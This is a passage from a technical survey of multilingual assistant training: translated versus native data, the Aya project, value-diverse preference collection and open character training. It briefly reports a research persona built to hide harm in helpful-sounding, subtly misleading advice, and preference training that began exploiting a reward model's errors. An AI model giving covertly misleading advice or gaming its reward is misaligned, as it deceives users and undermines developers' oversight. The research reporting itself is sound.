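Only 31 training steps on translated text lowered the score by 3.2 points, and the long on-policy training afterwards did not reverse the loss. Each figure comes from a single setup, but the loss is larger than the spread between the eight judges. Translation quality also affected fluency. Models tuned directly on translated No Robots answers scored 85.7 for fluency when the translator was Tower-Plus, 75.5 with NLLB and 68.2 with a small older translator.

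The method addresses only wording. The requests still came from English, so they kept their original subjects. The experiment also couldn't show much about formality, because Norwegians have almost stopped using the formal pronoun *De*. The judge also had to assess whether the tone was suitably casual, polite and friendly, so training may have changed the assistant's persona too, but the researchers didn't measure that.

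### How quickly Swedish models lose idiomatic wording

In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026), the model never has to write anything. It reads two versions of a sentence, and the test records which one it finds less surprising, as measured by

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. Some pairs contrast correct Swedish with a grammatical error. Others contrast an idiom with a plausible variant, such as "comparing apples and oranges" instead of the Swedish "comparing apples and pears". Still others contrast natural Swedish with translationese.

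The table shows how often two models preferred the better version before and after instruction tuning on translated data. Guessing would score 50%. Both models learned English first and then had further pretraining on Swedish. The larger model's further pretraining also included Danish and Norwegian.

| Test | 135M model, before (%) | 135M model, after (%) | 8B model, before (%) | 8B model, after (%) |
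|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or missing words | 95.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Wrong choice of word | 85.6 | 80.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Idioms | 81.8 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Natural Swedish or translationese | 69.4 | 50.0 | 82.1 | 59.7 |

After tuning on translated data, the models' grammar barely changed, but the small model lost its preference for natural phrasing over translationese, and the large one lost most of it. The phrasing test used only 98 pairs for one model and 134 for the other, but the drops are too large to be chance. Kunz tracked the small model step by step through tuning and found that the loss came early, so using less translated data may not prevent it.

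Kunz translated the small model's training data with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to write natural, idiomatic Swedish, and found little obvious translationese in 20 conversations checked by hand. Translation may not be the only reason the preference weakened. Idioms are more common in speech, and instruction data tends to be formal and technical in any language, so tuning on natively written Swedish instructions might also have weakened it. A drift toward formal Swedish matters for persona whatever its cause.

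### Rewriting the requests

Developers can also repair translated data before training on it. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, asking GPT-4 to polish its own translations reduced the share of documents with substantial translationese from 43% to 25%. Telling the translator to write naturally, as Kunz did, seems to achieve little. In another of Li and colleagues' comparisons, such an instruction raised GPT-4's share from 50% to 53%.

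Mora and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, applied a similar step to the requests alone. They translated up to 10,000 English user requests into each of 12 European languages and had Gemma 3 27B rewrite them to sound natural. In further versions, Gemma also adapted the rewritten requests to the local culture or made them harder. It then answered every request in the target language, so none of the answers was a translation. The researchers trained a 7B Cohere model on each version and compared each trained model with one trained on the plain translations.

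| Requests used in training | Knowledge test (%) | Win rate, difficult requests (%) | Win rate, creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 52.5 | – | – |
| Natural wording | 53.1 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| Natural wording, adapted culture | 57.9 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Natural wording, harder task | 54.5 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| Half adapted, half harder | 57.2 | 67.7 | 66.9 |

Better wording alone clearly improved writing but barely improved knowledge. Changing what the requests were about helped more on both, so even a flawless translation of an American request would have missed much of the benefit. The win rates come from a language model's judgments, and the model may have learned a bias toward translationese. Human judges also preferred the mixed version to the plain one, but they evaluated only two languages, both with plenty of data.

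The results measure answer quality. Gemma wrote all the answers in this part of the data, so any persona the trained model picked up was Gemma's. If Gemma's manner differed between Latvian and Spanish, that difference would have passed to the trained model along with the better wording.

### Rebuilding tasks that translation breaks

Some requests stop making sense in translation. If the task is to correct an ungrammatical sentence, the translator may correct it while translating, and words that rhyme in English usually don't rhyme in Greek. For *EUROALPACA*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) used a Gemma 4 model to sort the 51,760 examples in a cleaned version of Alpaca. The model classified 54.0% as fully translatable and 24.6% as containing something that had to stay unchanged, such as computer code. It rebuilt the other 21.4% as equivalent tasks in the new language. Finally, it checked and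 corrected every example.

The researchers produced versions in 50 European languages and regional varieties and used them to further tune four small instruction-tuned models, one language at a time. The main test used instructions that a program can check, such as to write a required number of words. A second test measured how many words and phrases an answer shared with a reference answer.

| Further training on | Instructions followed (%) | Overlap with reference answers (0 to 1) |
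|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.9 | 0.124 |
| Direct translation | 21.7 | 0.203 |
| Rebuilt tasks, before the final check | 31.2 | 0.207 |
| EuroAlpaca | 34.9 | 0.223 |

Direct translation lowered accuracy by 29.8% compared with the original models, while EuroAlpaca raised it by 12.9%. A developer who looked only at the overlap scores would have concluded that direct translation had worked.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rebuilding tasks. NLLB, one of the weaker translators in the Norwegian experiment, did the direct translation, whereas a much larger and newer model rewrote and corrected EuroAlpaca. Nobody tested how well that model would have done by translating everything itself. An older dataset, Bactrian-X, also did slightly better than EuroAlpaca in the 20 languages they share, at 40.1% to 38.5%. It pairs translated requests with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote directly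 in the target language, which again suggests that translating answers does more harm than translating requests.

### Human editing in Urdu

In *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026), six bilingual students identified the items that depended on Western culture in three English test sets on helpfulness, safety and honesty. They adapted these items, for example by replacing "John" with "Ali" or American driving rules with Pakistani ones. The translation model NLLB then translated the test sets into Urdu, and the students corrected the translations using the government's official dictionary. Of the 17,846 items, 15,177 needed no cultural adaptation.

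The annotators considered 92% of the items sampled from Alpaca, one of the three sources, suitable for direct translation. EuroAlpaca's sorting model had accepted only 54% of nearly the same dataset. The Pakistani annotators were checking for foreign culture, while the model was used to find tasks that depend on the form of the language or on exact strings. Neither check covered formality, such as the choice among Urdu's three words for "you". The annotators' rules for adaptation covered only facts, idioms, names and everyday objects.

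On Pak3H, all the models tested did better on helpfulness in English than in Urdu, and the gap was larger on the culturally adapted items than on the directly translated ones. A benchmark made only by translation would have missed that difference. But adaptation changed the questions as well as the language. A model might do badly on a question about Pakistani law because it knows little about Pakistan, in which case it would do badly in English too. Hashmat and colleagues did not test the models on the adapted questions in English, which would have settled this. Because Pak3H is an evaluation set, it also can't show how much training on edited data would help.

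### When translation is worth the damage

Translation has three advantages. It reaches languages in which nobody has written training data, and one translated version of Alpaca covers 132 of them. It also takes little computing time. Kunz translated 456,780 conversations in 144 hours on one type of graphics processor, a little over a second each. Finally, it keeps the content equal across languages, which matters more for persona than for most other purposes. If the Hindi and Russian examples contain the same bad poem and the same frank verdict, they show the same level of candor, whereas examples written separately might not.

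Better adaptation can make training examples less alike across languages. Sant and colleagues compared corresponding examples on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Okapi, a plain translation, scored 0.867. EuroAlpaca scored 0.860, so rebuilding a fifth of the tasks barely reduced similarity. Bactrian-X, whose answers were written separately in each language, scored 0.800.

The damage is also limited. For *Dialects of Translationese*, Kunz trained small models on English text translated from 24 languages and compared them with a model trained on native English. With a gigabyte of training text, the best translation-trained model scored 74.4% on a grammar test, against 75.4% for the native model. The gap was wider when the models predicted ordinary English web pages. The best perplexity from translated text was 21.0, against 15.3 for the native model (lower is better). Translating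 into English is relatively easy, so translating into Swahili or Urdu probably does more damage.

Translating requests usually does more good than harm, provided that someone repairs the tasks that translation breaks and adapts the most foreign subjects. This is because the model reads the requests but does not learn to imitate them. The same reasoning may apply to the constitution in character training. Translated answers are harder to justify where the model already writes the language well, because its own answers are likely to be more natural. If it writes the language badly, as Llama 2 did Icelandic, on-policy training has little fluency to preserve, and translated answers may be the best available. Translated answers can also serve as the rejected answers in preference pairs, as in the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

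A fluent Norwegian answer can be warm or cold, so good wording does not guarantee the right persona. Both German versions of the advice about the brother would likewise pass any test of naturalness. The most encouraging Norwegian result, that the judge needn't be fluent, may not hold for persona. The judges didn't affect fluency because it came from pretraining and they weren't instructed to reward it. In character training the judge does reward the trait, so a judge that scores Norwegian bluntness as rudeness would train the model not to be blunt.

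Formality is easier to control once a developer has chosen a level. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023), five sample translations were enough to make a model follow the requested formality in German with high accuracy. A developer could use this method to translate one set of in-character answers twice, once with *du* and once with *Sie*, and train a model on each. If German speakers then rated one assistant as much warmer than the other, the difference would come from the level of formality, which the English data did not specify.

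## Data written by native speakers and the Aya project

Developers can avoid translated wording by asking speakers of each language to write the requests and answers. The largest attempt is Aya, a volunteer project of Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs). According to Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, the idea came from the lab's community of independent researchers, who wanted better AI for the people of their own regions and started work in January 2023.

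Aya's volunteers produced instruction data, in which each request has one answer, not preference data. A model can learn from their examples how a Yoruba speaker answers a question, but not which of two Yoruba answers is better.

### Writing, editing and reviewing

Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. Anyone fluent in a language could join, with or without knowledge of AI, and nearly half of them used a phone. The project's website offered three tasks:

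1. Writing. A volunteer wrote a new request and its answer, ideally about the culture, history or literature of their region.
2. Editing. A volunteer rated an existing example and improved the request, the answer or both. Some of these examples came from other volunteers and some from older datasets. The organizers had also loaded about a million machine-translated pairs as starting material.
3. Reviewing. A volunteer judged whether an edited example was good.

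Volunteers earned two points for a new example and up to three for an edit, and a public leaderboard showed the totals. Halfway through, the organizers added a quality score that used ratings from other volunteers. They also urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became noticeably longer. On average, editing made an answer 25% longer.

Length is part of an assistant's manner, so this guideline affected manner as well as quality. If speakers of some language normally answer a factual question in five words, the guideline discouraged that habit. Data written by native speakers therefore did not necessarily keep each language's own conventions.

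Aya's organizers let the volunteers decide how formal to be, and the volunteers followed the norms of their own community or matched the tone of the request. Volunteers who were unsure were to imagine the "voice" they would expect a language model to have. This was the closest the project came to describing a character, and each volunteer could imagine a different one.

### 204,000 human examples and 513 million others

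The Aya Dataset, the part that people wrote or edited, has 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

| Origin of the example | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New, from a volunteer | 138,844 | 68.0 |
| Edited version of a volunteer's example | 43,641 | 21.4 |
| Edited version of an example made with a template | 11,013 | 5.4 |
| Edited machine translation | 7,757 | 3.8 |
| Edited example from xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 | 1.4 |

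About 11% of the dataset did not start as a volunteer's own text. An edit counted if it changed at least five characters, so some edited translations may still read like translations.

When a volunteer's example has been edited, the dataset keeps both versions. They resemble a preference pair in which the edited answer is the better one. A developer who trained on such pairs with DPO would have to correct for length, or the model would mainly learn to write longer answers.

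The Aya Collection is about 2,500 times larger, with 513 million examples in 114 languages. Most of the work was automatic. One method used templates to turn records from existing datasets into requests and answers. A film review labeled "positive" becomes a request to say whether the reviewer liked the film. Fluent speakers wrote templates in their own languages, so the wording can be natural, but one template may appear thousands of times, and the answers often leave little room to show any particular manner. The other method was machine translation of 19 datasets into 101 languages, which introduced the usual flaws of translated text.

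Volunteers approved of about 81% of the new examples they reviewed, compared with about 50% of the xP3 examples. These votes measure perceived quality and came from the same community that wrote the new examples.

The number of examples in each language depended on who was willing to write. Malagasy has the most, at 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, at 79. English makes up only about 2%. Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions and African ones for 27.4%. Singh and colleagues describe a Burmese group of 35 that stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Telugu volunteers added as many poems as they could find in a traditional form, the *Sathakam*, which chatbots could barely handle and a translated English dataset would not have contained.

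### From 101 languages to 23

Cohere used this data in a series of models, beginning with Aya 101 in February 2024. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes tuning mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, to follow instructions in 101 languages, about half of which have little data. Three months later, *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) presented two models for only 23 languages.

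The Aya 23 paper gives three reasons for covering fewer languages than Aya 101. First, Aya 101 had to use mT5 because few other base models had been pretrained on 101 languages, but mT5 dated from 2019 and was weaker than newer models. Second, a model of fixed size has to divide its capacity among its languages, so adding one can worsen its performance in the others, which is known as the curse of multilinguality. Third, it is hard to teach a model a new language after pretraining, so Aya 23 covers only languages in which Cohere had pretrained its Command R model.

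The smaller Aya 23 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Aya 101 in 82.4% of comparisons across ten languages and lost 14.3%. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, not their character. Aya 23 covers fewer languages than Aya 101, but it also has a better base model and different training data, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from covering fewer languages.

The human-written examples were a very small part of the data for both generations.

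| Source of training examples | Aya 101 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and existing datasets | 188.6 million | 55.7 million |
| Machine-translated datasets | 7.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Answers from a Cohere model | 6.8 million | 1.63 million |
| Aya Dataset | 199,500 | 55,000 |

In each case the Aya Dataset supplied about one example in a thousand. Its share of the actual training may have been larger, because developers can show a model some sources more often than others. Still, the success of these models is weak evidence about the value of data written by native speakers.

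The proportions matter even more for persona. Templates mostly teach short, impersonal answers, so Aya 23 would have learned to write at length in Turkish or Korean largely from Command R+. That model wrote 1.63 million answers directly in the 23 languages, about 30 for every human-written one. If Command R+ is warmer in Turkish than in Korean, Aya 23 probably learned that difference.

### Tiny Aya and the return to 70 languages

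Coverage widened again in early 2026 with Tiny Aya, a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters each. Because adding languages late is difficult, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, pretrained a new model on 70 languages from the start. They gave extra weight to languages with little text, and designed the tokenizer so that it would not split text in scripts such as Khmer and Telugu into unusually many tokens.

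For post-training, they translated data into the missing languages and rewrote some of the requests using Mora and colleagues' method. For part of the data, three large models each answered a request in the target language, and one of them, Cohere's Command A, combined the best parts of the three answers. Command A therefore produced the final version of many answers in dozens of languages. This could make the assistant's manner more uniform across languages than answers from thousands of volunteers would, but only as uniform as Command A's own manner is.

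On open-ended requests in 66 languages, the general version, Tiny Aya Global, scored 86.9 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 between languages. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 77.6, with a standard deviation of 24.9. GPT-4.1 scored the responses for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, so consistent scores across languages do not show that the persona is consistent.

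*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a less favorable result. Compared with other models of up to 9 billion parameters, Tiny Aya did relatively well in the languages with the most data and poorly in those with less. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because this test measured linguistic ability and included languages such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, which are not among Tiny Aya's 70. But according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base*, the model may also handle sarcasm, figurative language and cultural nuance less reliably in its lowest-resource languages. An assistant that recognizes sarcasm in French but not in Wolof will seem to have a different sense of humor in each language.

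### Preference training in the later models

In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) added preference training to the models that followed Aya 23 and cover the same 23 languages. For each request, they collected answers from a pool of models and scored them with Cohere's own reward model. They first trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Then the model wrote new answers, the reward model ranked them, and DPO continued on pairs of these answers. They repeated this second stage three times and stopped there because further rounds added little and sometimes taught the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

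The two stages together worked better than either alone and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B, again a measure of quality, by 7.1 points. This suggests that fixed pairs and the model's own answers complement each other, which the earlier comparison of DPO and RLOO could not show.

Salamanca and colleagues, by contrast, gave Tiny Aya Global only a minimal stage of preference training, which taught the model its name and the languages it supports while keeping its answers safe in many languages. They kept the stage short so that the model would not forget earlier training and others could adapt it more easily. A name is a very small part of an assistant's persona, so the newest Aya models are not a test of whether multilingual preference training can give an assistant the same candor or warmth in every language.

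They do provide some evidence about one expressed value, the refusal to help with harmful requests. On a safety test in ten languages, Tiny Aya Global answered safely 91.1% of the time on average and 87.0% in its worst language. Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in languages with examples in the instruction data, and concluded that safe answers in Swahili required safe Swahili examples. If the same is true of candor, training it in a few languages will not be enough to spread it to the rest. Command A judged the safety of the answers and had also shaped the training answers, so the scores may partly reflect how closely Tiny Aya's answers resemble Command A's.

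Such scores can also reflect a model's incompetence rather than its values. Qwen3 4B answered safely only 1.6% of the time in its worst language. In Swahili, 91% of its answers were invalid and 7% were unsafe, so the main problem was that it could not answer properly.

### Preferences from people

Aya Expanse was trained on a reward model's rankings, partly because few people have ranked answers in languages other than English. Dang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most preference datasets were exclusively in English and that the few multilingual ones were often of low quality.

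OpenAssistant was an early exception. According to Singh and colleagues, more than 13,500 people contributed to over 10,000 conversations, of which 42.8% are in English. Volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation and ranked alternative replies, so the project supplies both instruction and preference data. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference averages only about 3,100 pairs per language across its 13 languages.

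Meta's Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025, is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that it contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation of the choice, which ordinary preference pairs lack.

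Zhang and colleagues justify the effort by saying that current preference datasets are almost exclusively in English. By 2026 that claim was too strong, because OpenAssistant, HelpSteer3-Preference, the Chatbot Arena release and compar:IA all included other languages. The compar:IA dataset has more votes than Community Alignment has comparisons, though its data is mostly in French and comes from self-selected visitors. Preference data is still scarce for most languages; HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, covers only a fifth as many languages as the Aya Dataset.

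### Why ordinary samples hide disagreement

Developers usually collect preferences by having a model write several answers independently and asking a person to choose. This works badly if all the answers express the same values. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a religious reader still has to pick one and will choose based on length or tone. The dataset then doesn't record the disagreement, however many people take part.

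Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, meaning individual autonomy. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three answers to express opposite values or a balance between them, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

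Preferences varied widely within every country. Then 21 leading models answered the same requests, and a GPT-4o judge placed their answers on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The judge had agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and scale, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figure.

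This experiment also provides direct evidence of a persona gap between languages. The models showed the same lean in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved toward traditional and survival values. Professional translators prepared the requests, so clumsy translation is an unlikely cause, but the judge may have assessed Hindi differently from English.

When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average across models. If q is the chance that a single answer does, then

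chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − q)⁴

and 15% corresponds to a q of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per request to include a traditional one 60% of the time. The real number is probably higher, because some requests almost never draw such an answer. Nobody will read 23 answers before voting.

The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write all four answers together and telling it to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither value, so the models could already express both but usually did not by default.

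The researchers then tested whether training could move a model toward each of the four values. Four methods, including DPO and GRPO, had little success with the ordinary answers in PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, even though those answers came from 21 models. All four methods did much better with negatively correlated answers from a single model. The test measured the values that the trained models expressed, so it bears on persona more directly than most experiments with preference data. The results suggest that a developer who wants to change a trait needs answers that differ in that trait, and that collecting more ordinary comparisons may achieve nothing.

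A weakness of this method is that a devout reader in Brazil might find the model's version of a traditional answer a caricature. People in this dataset choose among answers written by a model, whereas Aya's volunteers wrote their own. Asking native speakers to write some of the contrasting answers would combine the two approaches but cost more.

### Whose voice the volunteers give

More than two thirds of Aya's volunteers were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. India had the most volunteers, with 346. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples may contain a lot about France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal, and that nobody contributed in the regional dialects of Malay. People who volunteer for a language project may also be unusually proud of their language and unusually interested in technology.

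Fluent authors are not always native ones, either. Of the 130 people who wrote in English, 95 spoke it as a second language.

A few people often did most of the writing in a language. The median number of contributors per language was 15. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single author. A model trained only on the Sindhi examples would presumably learn natural Sindhi, but it would also learn one person's way of writing.

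This can create a persona gap by accident. Suppose that people's candor varies equally in two language communities, with the same average, and that 15 randomly chosen people in each write equal numbers of examples. Let s be the standard deviation of candor between authors. The average candor of the examples will then differ between the two languages by chance, with a standard deviation of

s × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.37 s

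With one author per language, this rises to 1.41 s. Unequal contributions, which were typical in Aya, make it larger than 0.37 s even with 15 authors. Translated examples avoid this problem because the same people wrote the source text for every language. Native authorship can therefore make an assistant's persona less consistent between languages, even as it makes the assistant sound more natural in each one. The effect was probably small in the Aya models because there were so few human-written examples.

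Community Alignment's annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, whereas Zhang and colleagues count OpenAssistant among the datasets with unrepresentative annotators. But a representative sample of preferences does not describe a single character, because annotators disagree, and preference training tends to resolve their disagreements in favor of the majority.

The DPO formula shows how strongly. If 60% of Italian speakers prefer a secular answer to a traditional one and 40% prefer the reverse, the average loss over all their choices is lowest when

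σ( β × difference between the two log-ratios ) = 0.6

With β at 0.1, the difference has to be about 4.05. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the secular one about 58 times as often as the traditional one, or 98% of the time. If the preferences in Hindi were reversed, the same training would make the Hindi assistant give the traditional answer 98% of the time. A 20-percentage-point difference in opinion would become a gap of about 97 points in behavior. Real training usually stops well before this limit, and people's preferences in all five countries centered roughly on the balanced answers, so actual differences may be smaller. Even so, separate preference data from each language community could widen a persona gap while pleasing more people in each community.

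Native speakers can also write for one character if they all work from the same description of it instead of imagining a voice. Writers in every language could answer the same requests, and other speakers could check the wording and whether the answers fit the description. Without a shared description, it would take about 50 equally active writers per language to reduce the accidental difference to 0.2 s. If the description halved the variation between writers, 13 would be enough.

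## Character training in more than one language

A shared written description could help native writers in different languages portray the same character. Character training also starts from such a description, but models write the examples instead of people. Developers have published little about how they do it. In the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Nathan Lambert describes the methods as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. *Open Character Training*, which he co-wrote with Maiya and colleagues, presents an open version and is therefore the best place to see which parts of the process depend on language.

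### From ten statements to a persona

Maiya and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) in three stages to adopt each of 11 personas. Some personas, such as the sarcastic and poetic ones, are mostly about style. Others are about values: the "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one is gentle and validating, and the "misaligned" one hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

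1. Constitution. The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" and adds that the teasing must stay respectful.
2. Distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, served as the teacher. It received the constitution in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and answered requests in character. The model being trained, the student, answered the same requests without those instructions. DPO then used the teacher's answers as the preferred ones and the student's as the rejected ones.
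3. Introspection. The student, now partly in character, wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then used these 12,000 transcripts for instruction tuning.

The requests in the second stage came partly from LIMA and partly from a new set written to give the model a chance to act on each statement in the constitution. An ordinary request, such as a question about train times, gives it little chance to tease. Maiya and colleagues found that the model learned the character from far fewer examples with the new requests, which supports the earlier suspicion that a handful of ordinary examples would teach a trait poorly.

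The constitution itself never appears in the preference data. The student sees only a request and two answers, so it learns the character as its default behavior, not as a response to an instruction. The loss was

total loss = DPO loss + 0.1 × (−log-probability of the teacher's answer) + penalty for drifting from the original model

The DPO loss can fall just because the rejected answer becomes less probable. The second term in the training objective rewards the student for making the teacher's answer more probable, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's wording. In another language, it would also learn any clumsy wording in the teacher's answers. Because the two answers in each pair come from different models, the student also picks up features of GLM's style that are unrelated to the constitution.

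In the third stage, the student writes all the text itself. Its reflections restate the constitution and add details that nobody specified. A Llama model with the "nonchalant" persona, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The conversations between copies of the student were more varied than the reflections, which made the trained model's answers less repetitive.

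### Which traits the models choose

Models' descriptions of their own personalities agree only weakly with how people perceive them. Maiya and colleagues therefore tested what the models chose to do. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers collected 25,000 such judgments on pairs drawn from about 150 traits and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If E(a) and E(b) are the scores of two traits,

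probability that the model chooses a over b = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(b) − E(a)) / 400))

With equal scores the probability is one half, and with a lead of 200 points it is about 76%.

Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was enthusiastic and sometimes anxious. The rank correlation between the models' trait scores averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after each model was trained on the loving constitution. Each model's scores also spread further apart, indicating stronger likes and dislikes. The constitutions described only desired behavior, but training also suppressed opposing traits. For instance, both the loving and the flourishing models became less inclined to be arrogant.

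Three models with different personas moved toward the same persona after training on the same description. One model's Hindi and Russian personas might converge in the same way if it trained on the description in both languages. However, each of the three models was itself trained on the description, so the result does not show what would happen in a language that the training left out.

A high rank correlation can also hide a difference between languages in how strongly the assistant favors a trait. Suppose an assistant ranks its traits in the same order in Hindi and Russian, but "warm" scores 1,400 in Hindi and 1,200 in Russian. The rank correlation is 1, yet against a trait that scores 1,000 in both languages, the assistant would choose warmth 91% of the time in Hindi and 76% in Russian. A test for this difference has to compare the strength of each trait as well as the order.

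GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so the test may partly measure how well the students learned GLM's version of a loving answer. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

### Staying in character under pressure

To test whether the personas were more than role-play, the researchers gave the models 500 requests and added one of eight instructions, such as to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A small classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Personas created by a system prompt often disappeared. Activation steering, which adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations, was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average.

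In a second test, the original model answered a request in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a persona's answers and rarely mistakes other answers for them.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
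| Constitution and distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Without the introspection stage, the plain first answer more often made the model return to its old manner. Qwen was the hardest to change. Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that Qwen models have more rigid personalities than Llama or Gemma.

A change of language might draw a model back in the same way. If a conversation in Hindi brings out habits learned from Hindi web text, a weakly learned persona could give way to them. Researchers could easily adapt the second test by starting a conversation with a trained model in English, asking it to continue in Hindi, and checking whether the persona persists. If this reasoning is right, the introspection stage may matter more for transfer between languages than within English.

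The trained models' answers were also more coherent than those produced by steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of general ability only for the misaligned persona, whose constitution prescribes subtly misleading answers. With that persona, Llama's score on the ARC science questions fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. They do not discuss a loss on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen's score there fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of only about one point. This result is odd for a persona meant to tell hard truths, though Qwen gained more than ten points on another benchmark.

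### The English behind the results

Everything in Maiya and colleagues' pipeline is in English, including the constitutions, the reflective prompts and the instructions used to break the personas. They chose the 500 test requests from a dataset of high-quality English conversations. WildChat may be an exception because its users write in many languages, but the researchers report no separate results for other languages. Their classifier is built on ModernBERT, which was trained mainly on English, so testing robustness in Korean or Hindi would require a different classifier.

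The experiment therefore measures the assistant persona directly, unlike most work on multilingual preference data, but it gives no evidence about whether that persona is consistent between languages. The ability benchmarks were also in English. Dobler and colleagues found that training in one language can damage performance in others, and English scores would not show such damage.

To extend the method, a developer has to decide which texts to put into other languages. The table separates the texts the student model learns to imitate from those that affect it indirectly.

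| Text | What can change with the language | Does the student imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Meaning and strength of trait words | No, but the teacher follows it |
| Requests | Subjects, and occasions for the trait | No |
| Teacher's answers | Wording, jokes, form of address | Yes |
| Student's plain answers | Wording and default manner | No, training moves it away from them |
| Reflections | How the assistant describes itself | Yes |
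| Conversations with a copy | Manner over several turns | Yes |
| Tests | Trait words and the judge's understanding | No |

The two answers in a preference pair need to be in the same language. If the teacher answered a German request in English and the student answered it in German, DPO would teach the student to reply in English. This can easily happen when the constitution is in English. When Yoo and colleagues put English role-play instructions before requests in other languages, Qwen3-32B frequently answered in English, so they translated the instructions as well. A developer who keeps the constitution in English would have to check the language of every answer.

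### Gentle teasing in German

Suppose a German user writes that her third houseplant this year has died and asks what to buy next. In English, an assistant with the humorous persona might answer: "Three in one year? Let's find you one with a strong will to live. I'm rooting for you both." The developer can get the same behavior in German in three ways.

One option is to **translate the constitution**, so that the teacher reads the ten statements in German and writes German answers. The translator has to choose a word for "tease". *Necken* is affectionate and can be flirtatious, as in the proverb *Was sich liebt, das neckt sich* ("those who love each other tease each other"). *Aufziehen* is closer to kidding someone, and *auf die Schippe nehmen* to making fun of them. The choice could affect every answer the teacher writes, and the student would then learn a more affectionate or more mocking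 character than the English one. But a constitution has only about ten sentences, so several native speakers can review every word.

The teacher also has to understand the translated constitution well. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on English questions, changing only the language of the role instruction. The model answered 52.4% correctly with an English instruction and 24.9% with a Khmer one, about what guessing would score on four-choice questions. The researchers caution that mixing languages and the model's poor Khmer may explain much of the drop, and they measured accuracy, not persona. A teacher that reads Khmer badly might show no recognizable character when given a Khmer constitution, though a German constitution should cause far less trouble.

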